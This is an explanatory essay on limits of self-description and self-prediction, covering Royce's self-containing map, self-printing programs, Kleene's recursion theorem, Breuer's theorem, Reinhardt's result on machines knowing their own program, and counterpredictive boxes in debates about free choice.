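So far, Edith's file has been kept outside her. Suppose she memorises it. The map of her neurons at noon on 3 June 2025 raises no special difficulty, because that moment has passed. But memorising the map changes her neurons, so a file on Edith as she is now would have to describe her memory of the file. If she memorised that description too, she would have a new memory to describe, and it is hard to see where this could stop.

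The American philosopher Josiah Royce gave the classic version of the problem in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite* (1899). He imagines levelling a patch of ground in England and drawing on it a map that shows every detail of the country's surface. The map is one of those details, so it must contain a map of itself, which must contain a still smaller map, and so on. Royce saw nothing puzzling about an ordinary rough map of England drawn there, since the regress starts only when the map has to be perfect.

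At a scale of 1:1000, the first map would be about 600 metres long and the second about 60 centimetres. The fifth would be a few atoms across, and the sixth would be smaller than an atom. A real map-maker would have to stop somewhere, which would leave the whole map imperfect.

Royce didn't think a perfect map was a contradiction. He used Richard Dedekind's definition of infinity, on which a collection is infinite if we can pair its members one to one with the members of just a part of it. The whole numbers pass this test, since we can pair each number with its double, but no finite collection does. So a perfect map of England inside England requires England to have infinitely many details. Royce thought the self, in its complete expression, was an infinite system of this kind, though he didn't claim this of our mental life from moment to moment.

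The regress therefore prevents anything with finitely many parts from containing a complete description of itself if the description needs a separate mark for each part. But descriptions in words don't need one. A knitting pattern can include the instruction "repeat row 4 fifty times" instead of printing the row fifty times.

### A program that prints itself

A text can describe itself by using the same words twice. Kauffman (2011), in *Categorical Pairs and the Indicative Shift*, gives a miniature example. To "expand" a word is to write it down and then write it again in quotation marks, so expanding "bridge" gives:

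bridge "bridge"

Now consider the instruction:

expand "expand"

If we follow it, we write the word expand and then write it again in quotation marks. We have reproduced the instruction.

This relies on the reader's knowing what "expand" means. We can spell that out in the instruction itself:

Write out the following text, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the following text, then write it again in quotation marks:"

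Again, anyone who follows the instruction ends up with an exact copy of it. The copy contains the quoted words twice, once without quotation marks, as the instructions, and once within them, as the data that those instructions work on. The quotation doesn't contain a smaller quotation of itself, so there is no regress.

Programmers call a program that does this a quine, after the philosopher who described Ralph and the man in the brown hat. Lecture notes from Ohio State University (2018) include a three-line example in Python. The first line stores the text of the other two in a list. The second prints the list as data, and the third prints each item as an instruction.

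We might still expect a machine to be larger than any machine whose description it prints. Lawrence University's *A machine that prints its own description* shows how to avoid this by dividing the machine into two parts, which we can call the printer and the finisher:

1. The printer writes the finisher's code on a tape.
2. The finisher reads the tape and works out the code of a printer that would write exactly that text.
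3. The finisher writes the printer's code in front of its own, so the tape now holds the code of the whole machine.

The printer stores the finisher's code, but the finisher computes the printer's code from what the printer has written. If each part had to store the other's code, each would have to be longer than the other, which is impossible.

John von Neumann used a similar division in the late 1940s to design a machine that could build a copy of itself. One component, the constructor, builds whatever a tape describes. Another, the copier, copies the tape without interpreting it. The tape describes both components but not itself. The machine first builds a new constructor and copier from the tape, then copies the tape and attaches the copy to them. Living cells do much the same with DNA, which they read to make proteins and copy when they divide.

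### Kleene's recursion theorem

A program can do more with its own code than print it. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that for every program *p* with two inputs, there is a program *q* such that, for every input *r*,

*q*(*r*) = *p*(*q*, *r*).

The right-hand side is the result of running *p* with the code of *q* as its first input and *r* as its second. If one side never finishes running, neither does the other.

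For anything a program can do with a piece of code, some program does it with its own code. If *p* returns its first input, *q* prints its own code. Lecture notes from Florida State University derive a self-printing program this way. If *p* counts the characters in its first input, *q* prints its own length.

*The Recursion Theorem* proves the result by generalising the self-printing program. We can sketch a proof using the diagonal construction, with programs in place of formulas:

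- For any program *x* with two inputs, let *s*(*x*) be the program that takes an input *r* and runs *x* on the code of *x* and *r*. Writing *s*(*x*) is a mechanical job, because it only means storing the code of *x* as the first input.
- Given *p*, write a program *g* that takes *x* and *r*, works out *s*(*x*), and runs *p* on *s*(*x*) and *r*.
- Let *q* be *s*(*g*).

Then *q*(*r*) = *g*(*g*, *r*) = *p*(*s*(*g*), *r*) = *p*(*q*, *r*), as the theorem requires.

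The theorem doesn't imply that every program can obtain its own code. A program that prints "7" and stops never does. But whatever job we have in mind, we can write a program that does it with full access to its own code. That code is a third-person description. (Whether an agent that has such a string can know that the code is its own is another matter.)

### The code and the current state

These programs avoid the regress by describing their code, which stays the same while they run. But Edith was trying to describe her present condition. An equivalent description of a program would cover its full current state, including everything in its memory and the point it has reached in its instructions. The code alone doesn't contain this information.

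A program that receives no input and uses no randomness needs only its own code and a step counter to have an exact description of its current state, because the code and the number of steps taken determine the whole state. The description might be "the state that *q* reaches after 5,000 steps". This is compressed, in the way that "2 to the power of 1,000" is a short description of a number with 302 digits. The program could work out the full state by simulating its own first 5,000 steps, but it would be in a different state by the time it finished.

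Most agents do receive input. Edith's genes and upbringing don't determine whether a lorry is about to pass her window, but a passing lorry would change her state. An agent like this has to learn its state by some kind of measurement, and there are limits on how well it can do so.

### Breuer's theorem

Breuer argues in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995) that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds in both classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance plays a part. The observer can be any measuring apparatus, not just a person.

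The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the set-up. After a measurement, the apparatus is in some state, which we can call its reading. Each reading is compatible with certain states of the whole system. A perfectly accurate measurement would need, for every state of the whole, a reading compatible with that state alone. Breuer makes two main assumptions:

- The system contains more than the apparatus, so at least two of its states differ only outside the apparatus.
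- Readings are consistent. If a reading indicates a certain state of the whole, then the apparatus must show that reading when the whole is in that state.

A small example shows how the proof works. Let the apparatus be a switch, which is either up or down, and let the whole system be the switch and a lamp. The system has four possible states: up-on, up-off, down-on and down-off. The switch is up in both up-on and up-off, so by the second assumption only the reading "up" could indicate either state. Since the same reading would have to indicate both, the apparatus can't distinguish them.

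Adding more switches doesn't help, because *n* switches have 2ⁿ readings, while the switches and the lamp together have 2ⁿ⁺¹ states. Mayburov (2018), in *Relational Quantum Measurements, Information, and State Collapse*, similarly explains the theorem by pointing out that an observer inside a system has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways of varying, than the whole system.

The theorem rules out only a method that would correctly infer the complete present state in all four states of the switch and lamp. Suppose we wire the lamp to the switch so that the switch is up exactly when the lamp is on. The system is then always either up-on or down-off, so an agent who knew about the wiring could infer the complete present state from the switch alone. But if the wire broke and left the system in up-off, the agent would wrongly infer up-on, and nothing about the switch would reveal the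 mistake.

The agent's knowledge therefore depends on more than the reading. Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) make this explicit in *The View from Within*, using their own model of observers as physical systems. To learn anything from a record, an observer also needs to know how the measurement worked and what states the equipment could have started in. They treat this as background information, which need not be part of the record.

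Like the wired lamp, a compressed self-description escapes the theorem by relying on some regularity that rules out most conceivable states, so it need not distinguish all of them. Similarly, no method can shorten every possible computer file, because there are fewer short files than long ones. But many methods can shorten ordinary photographs, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

An agent can contain an approximate description of itself because such a description groups many states together. From the reading "up", we can correctly conclude that the system is in one of two states, though not which one. Edith can know that she is cold and has a scar on her thumb without distinguishing the countless arrangements of her atoms that would make this true. Royce's rough map of England caused no problem for the same reason.

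### Can an agent get round the limit by examining itself?

An agent that tries to do better by measuring the part of itself that does the measuring faces a general difficulty. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, points out that an observer inside a system has to interact with whatever it inspects, and the interaction alters both.

*Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (2024) gives an example in a simple model of classical particles. An observer can't learn an object's initial position, because the unknown momentum of one of the observer's own particles disturbs the measurement. The observer could use another particle to measure that momentum and then correct for the disturbance. But the second particle also has an unknown momentum, which disturbs the first particle's position, so this moves the uncertainty without removing it.

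Gonda and colleagues extend this model to observers whose record is their own complete physical state. Even these observers can learn only a limited amount about another object if their measurements must give the same result when repeated. If they also have only partial information about the initial state of their equipment, they can learn at most half of the object's variables. These results depend on the laws of the model, which are much simpler than real physics. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) use a more general model in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* to argue that adding a component to monitor a system can't give the system a complete representation of itself.

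*Undecidable classical properties of observers* (Aerts, 2018) reaches a related conclusion by a diagonal argument, without counting states. Suppose each state of an observer is a readiness to test for some property and answer "yes" or "no". The argument concerns, roughly, the property of being in a state in which the observer would answer "no" if it tested itself. If some state tested perfectly for this property, an observer in that state would answer "yes" about itself exactly when it answered "no". So the observer has at least one property that it can't perfectly observe. This property is contrived, and the argument doesn't rule out an observer measuring ordinary properties of itself, such as its temperature.

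In all these cases, the facts the agent can't record are ordinary third-person facts. Breuer's theorem implies that an observer can't measure certain quantum correlations between itself and an outside system. According to the encyclopedia, a second apparatus outside both can measure them. A nurse with a perfect scanner could record details of Edith's brain that Edith couldn't, but that record would not also describe the nurse. Lewis's two gods, by contrast, know every third-person fact, but neither knows which god he is.

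### Two runs of one program

We can reproduce the gods' problem with ordinary programs. Suppose an engineer starts the same program at the same moment on two identical computers, one in a red cabinet and one in a blue cabinet. The program has access to its full code, as Kleene's theorem allows. Each run also has a complete third-person account of both runs, including the fact that the engineer will switch off the computer in the red cabinet at noon and the one in the blue cabinet at midnight.

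The account has to describe the copies of itself that the two runs hold. It can do this by including a rule for producing its own text, as the self-printing program does. Because it doesn't have to contain those copies in full, it avoids the endless nesting of Royce's map.

The program's task is to print the colour of the cabinet it is running in. Suppose it gets no further input and uses no randomness. Both runs start in the same state, and each later state depends only on the code and the state before it, so the two runs are in the same state after every step. If one prints "red", the other prints "red" at the same moment, and the one in the blue cabinet is wrong. Rewriting the program can't fix this. Letting the runs exchange messages can't either, because each would send the same message at the same time.

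In the account, "the run in the red cabinet" is true of exactly one run, so these runs are easier to single out than Black's spheres. But both runs have the same code, so the code identifies the program (the type) and not a particular run of it (the token). Either run could truthfully print "I am a run of this program".

Now suppose the engineer adds a wire to each cabinet that supplies the digit 0 to the red one and 1 to the blue one, and records this in the account. The program then needs only an instruction to print "red" if it receives 0 and "blue" if it receives 1. That one bit is enough for it to be right in both cabinets, as it was for the gods.

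For an input to do this job, it has to differ between the runs, and the account has to record which run receives which input. We can compare several candidates:

| Input to each run | Does it differ? | Does the account match it to a cabinet? | Can the program print the right colour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's code | No | No | No |
| The time on a shared clock | No | No | No |
| Twenty coin tosses, not in the account | Almost certainly | No | No |
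| Twenty coin tosses, listed in the account | Almost certainly | Yes, if they differ | Almost certainly |
| The digit on the wire | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Separate sets of twenty tosses have about one chance in a million of matching. If they differ but the account doesn't list them, the runs are no longer in the same state, but neither has anything to connect its tosses with a colour. (A complete account would list them.)

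The program has to treat whatever arrives on the wire as information about the cabinet it is in, though it doesn't need a word for "I" to do that. If the engineer swapped the wires without correcting the account, both runs would print the wrong colour.

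## Can an agent know which program it is, or predict what it will do?

The engineer's program had access to its own code, but a program can have that access without knowing that the code is its own. Suppose somebody adds a page of instructions to Edith's file and claims that all her mathematical reasoning follows them. Could she establish that the claim is true? John Lucas argued in 1961 that she could refute it, whatever the instructions were, because minds can do something that no machine can. Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989.

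Lucas's argument starts from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. For any program *e* that lists sentences of arithmetic as theorems, the diagonal construction gives a sentence G that is true exactly when *e* does not list G. If *e* lists only truths, it can't list G, because listing G would make G false. So G is true, but *e* never lists it. Lucas held that a person can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, and concluded that for every machine there is a truth that a mind can produce and the machine can't.

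Benacerraf (1967), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, objected that Gödel proved only that if *e* is consistent, then G is true. A program with enough arithmetic can list that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, Lucas must also know that *e* is consistent, and he may not know this if *e* is a billion lines long.

Lucas must also know what the program is. If we gave him a machine in a locked box, he could watch its output for years without learning which sentence is its Gödel sentence. The same would be true if the machine were Lucas himself.

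Lucas imagined a contest in which an opponent keeps producing machines as models of the mind and Lucas finds the flaw in each. Benacerraf replied that the opponent is only human, so winning every round would show at most that Lucas could find the flaw in any machine that people are able to design.

Benacerraf then showed that if *e* in fact lists everything I can prove, I can't prove both that *e* includes basic arithmetic and that I can prove everything *e* lists. So perhaps I am a machine, but my program is so complicated that I can't find out which machine I am. In that case, Benacerraf joked, my own nature prevents me from obeying Socrates' instruction to know myself. In his reply, *Satan stultified* (republished in 2003), Lucas accepted that the argument needs philosophical premises as well as Gödel's mathematics.

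### Reinhardt's proof

The logician William Reinhardt turned Benacerraf's suggestion into a theorem in the 1980s. (Unlike Didehvar's argument about "I", the theorem doesn't depend on what a stubborn agent might deny.) Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, gives a short proof with every assumption in view. He sets aside whether machines can be conscious and treats an agent simply as a list of the sentences it knows. The sentences may be about arithmetic or about the agent's own knowledge. There are four assumptions:

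- The agent knows the laws of logic and the axioms of arithmetic. If it knows "if S, then T" and also knows S, it knows T.
- Whatever it knows is true.
- It knows that whatever it knows is true. That is, for every sentence S, it knows "If I know S, then S."
- It knows its program. That is, for every sentence S, it knows "I know S if and only if *e* lists S."

The agent can now reason as follows about the sentence G for program *e*:

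1. G is true if and only if *e* does not list G. (Arithmetic)
2. I know G if and only if *e* lists G. (Knowledge of its program)
3. So I know G if and only if G is false. (From lines 1 and 2)
4. If I know G, then G is true. (Knowledge of its truthfulness)
5. If G were false, I would know G, by line 3, and then G would be true, by line 4. So G is true.

The agent knows lines 1, 2 and 4, and the other lines follow by logic, so it knows G. Everything it knows is true, so G and line 2 are true. By line 2, *e* lists G. But by line 1, G is true only if *e* doesn't list it. This is a contradiction, so no agent meets all four assumptions.

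The proof concerns an agent that never makes a mistake and sees every consequence of what it knows. Charlesworth considers the assumption of this sort of infallibility a serious weakness in Gödel's own argument about the mind, because a formal system with even one inconsistency lets us deduce every sentence, including the false ones. Edith sometimes adds a restaurant bill wrongly, so the theorem applies at best to an idealised version of her.

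Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, says we can conclude only that I can't prove with mathematical certainty that I am program *e*. I could still have very good evidence for it, and Shapiro notes that Gödel made essentially the same point. For example, Edith could compare the program's output with her own answers for twenty years and never find a difference.

### Which kind of self-knowledge to give up

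The agent can keep its knowledge that it is truthful if it knows less about its program. In 2000 Timothy Carlson proved a conjecture of Reinhardt's, that a truthful agent can consistently know that it is truthful and that it is some machine or other. The difference lies in where "I know" comes:

- There is a program *e* such that I know that *e* lists what I know.
- I know that there is a program *e* that lists what I know.

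Reinhardt proved that an agent that knows it is truthful cannot know which program it is. Carlson showed that such an agent can still know that it is some program. Quine drew a similar distinction between believing that there are spies and believing of a particular person that he is a spy.

Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, proves that the other choice is possible too. He constructs a truthful machine that knows exactly which program it is but doesn't know that it is truthful. The construction has three steps:

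- For any program *n*, write down a set of axioms. They include arithmetic, the usual laws of knowledge, and "I know S if and only if *n* lists S" for every sentence S, but they don't include the agent's knowledge that it is truthful.
- A program can list everything that follows from these axioms. Call that program *f*(*n*), since we can work it out mechanically from *n*.
- By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is some *n* for which *n* and *f*(*n*) list the same sentences.

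So program *n* lists exactly what follows from axioms that identify the knower as program *n*. Alexander checks that all the axioms are true of this machine, so everything it lists is true.

Let G now be the sentence for program *n*. This machine can reach line 3 of Reinhardt's proof, that it knows G if and only if G is false. To finish the proof, it would have to know "If I know G, then G is true," which it doesn't. Alexander has shown that the machine is truthful, so we can finish the proof ourselves.

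It is sensible for the machine not to know this if we read "know" throughout as "am certain" and its list records its certainties. Edith has been certain of things that turned out to be false, so she doesn't claim that whatever she is certain of is true. The machine's position may seem strange on the usual reading of "know", because "If I know that the bridge is safe, then it is safe" looks true just because of what "know" means.

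### Is the program to blame?

Benacerraf added an appendix that casts doubt on his own reasoning. It concerns a sentence that is true exactly when I can't prove it. If I could prove it, it would be true, since nobody can prove a falsehood, and then I couldn't prove it. So I can't prove it, which makes it true. But I seem to have just proved it. This contradiction arises whether or not I am a machine. Wolfgang Schwarz similarly objects that Lucas's argument assumes we can reason coherently about our own mathematical knowledge.

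Reinhardt's version avoids the problem because its language attaches "I know that" to a sentence, as it does "not", instead of treating it as a property of code numbers. The diagonal construction needs such a property, so it can't directly produce a sentence that is true exactly when the agent doesn't know it.

However, "*e* lists" is a property of code numbers. If *e* is the agent's program, G is true exactly when the agent doesn't know it, but the agent can't recognise this until it learns that *e* is its program. It can then construct Benacerraf's paradox for itself. So an agent can safely know that it is truthful as long as it doesn't also know its code.

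### Does it matter that the program is mine?

The agent's reasoning used the word "I", but a name would work just as well. Suppose Edith, in hospital with no memory, knows that *e* lists exactly what Edith Marlow knows and that whatever Edith Marlow knows is true. She can go through the five lines with "Edith Marlow knows" in place of "I know". She then knows G. Since she is Edith Marlow, Edith Marlow knows G, and the contradiction follows even though she doesn't know who she is.

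The argument works even if Edith doesn't know that the program is hers. Suppose that *e* lists exactly what Edith knows, and that she has come across the code in a library book. She knows only one thing about the code, which is that if *e* lists G, then G is true. If G were false, *e* would list it, and so it would be true. So G is true, and Edith now knows this. But *e* lists whatever she knows, so it lists G, which makes G false. Benacerraf likewise wrote that if he met another machine with his program, he would face the same limit on what he could prove about it, whether or not he identified it with himself.

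The fact Edith can't know here is a third-person fact about a program, and someone else may know it. Alexander describes ranked collections of machines in which each machine knows the exact program of every machine and knows that those ranked below it are truthful. None of them knows that it is truthful itself.

Two machines couldn't get round this by vouching for each other either. Suppose A and B each knew the other's program and knew that it listed only truths. Let G be the sentence for A's program. B would know "If A's program lists G, then G is true." A could run B's program until it listed this conditional, and would accept it because A knows that B's program lists only truths. A would then know what it can't consistently know about its own program.

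So the limit depends on which agent the program belongs to, but not on whether the agent thinks of the program as "mine". An agent under Reinhardt's limit may know who it is and still miss a third-person truth that its neighbour knows, which is nearly the opposite of the position Lewis's two gods are in.

### A box that does the opposite

An agent that knew its program might hope to predict itself by running the program and looking at the result. But if it has to finish this simulation before it does anything else, it never does anything else. Suppose that it did finish, and printed its answer at step one million. It would have had to simulate a million steps first, which takes at least a million steps, and then print the answer. The run would be longer than itself. (There are shortcuts in easy cases. If the code contains nothing but "print 7", a glance at the code is enough.)

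A faster computer could correctly predict what a program will do by running the same program and finishing first, as long as the prediction didn't affect the program. But suppose a box has a slot and a lamp. At eleven o'clock, a predictor inserts a card that reads "on" or "off" to predict the lamp's state at noon. The box reads the card and sets the lamp to the opposite state. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), points out that such a machine is easy to build and that determinism doesn't rule it out.

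Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce the problem to one equation. Let *P* be the prediction and *A* the action, each of them 0 or 1. A correct prediction requires *P* = *A*. The box ensures that *A* = not-*P*. Put together, these give

*P* = not-*P*,

which has no solution. The box does with a card what G does in arithmetic, where the truth of G is always the opposite of what *e* lists.

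More information won't help the predictor. Suppose that it has a rule to write "off" whenever it can't find a correct answer. It can then work out that it will write "off" and that the lamp will be on. So it knows what will happen but can't put this on the card. (If the box could read the predictor's memory as well as the card, it could defy that prediction too.)

### Predictors inside and outside

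In a deterministic universe, the state at the start, *U*₀, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. It therefore fixes both the card and the lamp. Rummens and Cuypers compare a predictor inside the universe with one outside it, whose prediction *P*\* is not a physical event and affects nothing:

| | What is on the card | What the lamp does | What a correct prediction requires |
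|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor inside | *P* = *g*(*U*₀) | *A* = *h*(*U*₀) | *P* = *A* |
| Predictor outside | *P* = *g*(*U*₀) | *A* = *h*(*U*₀) | *P*\* = *A* |

Here *g* and *h* stand for whatever the laws do to the starting state. In the first row, three equations constrain two values. The first two equations fix both values, and nothing guarantees that they will match. In the second row, the last equation only has to fix a new value, *P*\*, so an outside predictor with full information can always succeed. No box could defy this predictor, because *A* would have to be the opposite of *P*\*, which equals *A*.

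Every actual predictor is part of the universe, but many have so little effect on the system they are predicting that we can treat them as outside it. Astronomers, for example, can ignore the effect of their calculations on Jupiter's orbit. Similarly, a woman in the next room who writes the prediction "on" in her notebook and keeps it shut is effectively outside the box.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that keeping a prediction secret doesn't always stop someone from defying it. He imagined a person who wants to defy a predictor and has all the predictor's information. She works out the prediction for herself and does something else. Scriven concluded that the information must either imply nothing about her choice or imply something false.

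Rummens and Cuypers reply that in a deterministic universe, complete information does imply what she will choose, but the predictor can't draw that conclusion in a way that she can duplicate in time. This seems right, because in Scriven's story she still learns the prediction, by calculating it herself instead of reading it on a card.

Scriven also pointed out that someone with *n* options can falsify at most *n* − 1 different predictions. If one person predicts that the lamp will be on and another that it will be off, one of them has to be right.

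### Porridge or prunes

The physicist Donald MacKay thought that facts like these explained free choice. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, he imagines someone choosing between porridge and prunes for breakfast. Suppose that the state of her brain settles her choice, and that an observer with unlimited powers of calculation deduces it. MacKay argues that the observer cannot offer her the prediction as infallible, because reading it would change the brain state from which he deduced it. If the observer revises the prediction to allow for this effect, he must then allow for the effect of the revision, and so on without end.

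MacKay then divides actions into three classes:

- Involuntary actions, such as a sneeze that has already begun, which an observer could predict to the person's face.
- Voluntary actions, which the brain may fully determine but which nobody can predict to the person with certainty.
- Spontaneous events, which nothing determines.

MacKay puts free and responsible choices in the second class. An observer who kept quiet could still predict them, but MacKay thinks the feeling of freedom is our power to defy anyone who tells us what we will choose.

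Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, doubts that the regress is unavoidable and suggests that the observer could look for a prediction that already accounts for its own effects. This sometimes works. Suppose a newspaper forecasts what percentage of local drivers will use Edith's bridge tomorrow, and a higher forecast keeps more of them away. If a forecast of *P* per cent leads 60 − *P*/2 per cent to use the bridge, the editor can solve *P* = 60 − *P*/2 to get 40. If the newspaper prints that forecast, 40 per cent of drivers will use the bridge.

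Rummens and Cuypers also mention an obedient device, which does whatever the prediction states, but they regard it as an exception. In general, they say, a prediction that affects its own subject won't have a solution. They offer no general theory of when it will, and for a box with one lamp we can simply list the possibilities:

| Box | If the card reads "off" | If the card reads "on" | Cards that come true |
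|---|---|---|---|
| Always off | off | off | "off" |
| Always on | on | on | "on" |
| Obedient | off | on | either |
| Contrary | on | off | neither |

Suppose an agent reads a card predicting which of two options it will choose, and then chooses. There are four possible ways of responding to the two cards, and only one makes both predictions false. With ten options, if we pick the response to each card at random, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one card would be correct if the agent read it. Real agents don't respond at random, but there is no reason to think that most of them would make every prediction false.

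MacKay's claim about voluntary choices is too strong. Edith has eaten porridge every morning for years. If she reads "Edith Marlow will choose porridge", she may still choose porridge, and do so freely. MacKay could answer that she had the power to choose prunes instead, so she was not bound to accept the prediction. That is true, but the contrary box also has the power to defy predictions, and nobody thinks it is free. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that unpredictability is neither sufficient nor necessary for freedom.

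MacKay had made a bolder claim about truth in a 1960 paper. As he put it in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970), a statement that would be nullified if the agent heard it has one truth-value for the agent and another for onlookers. If so, it would be wrong to say that Edith doesn't know a truth that the observer knows.

But we can describe the case without truths that vary from person to person. The observer wrote "Edith will choose porridge" in a closed notebook, and she chose porridge, so the sentence was true. If he had shown it to her, she might have chosen prunes, and the sentence would have been false for both of them. Fink similarly concludes that the person deciding is only ignorant, in the ordinary sense, of what they will choose.

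### A card for Edith Marlow

To defy a prediction deliberately, a person usually has to recognise that it is about her. Suppose Edith is in a contrary mood, and the nurse hands her a card that reads "Edith Marlow will choose porridge." If she knows who she is, she orders prunes. If she still has amnesia, she has no reason to change her mind, and the prediction may well come true even though she has read it.

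But a prediction can also make itself false when the agent doesn't recognise that the prediction is about them. For example, at one minute to nine, a loudspeaker by Edith's bed announces that Edith Marlow will be asleep at nine. The announcement wakes her, whoever she thinks Edith Marlow is. The contrary box also defeats predictions, though it has no thoughts about itself. These predictions fail because they reach something and change its behaviour, and a first-person thought is only one way that can happen.

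Unlike MacKay's observer, who can keep a prediction from her, Edith can't keep her own predictions from herself. If she works out before breakfast that she will choose porridge, that conclusion can affect what she chooses. In a contrary mood, she acts as both the predictor and the box, and may choose something else because she predicted porridge.

She can avoid this by keeping the answer somewhere else. Suppose a scanner records her brain and everything that will affect it before breakfast, and a computer works out what she will choose and prints the result on a card, which is locked in a drawer until ten. The card can hold the correct answer to her question, "What will I choose?", because she won't see it until she has eaten.
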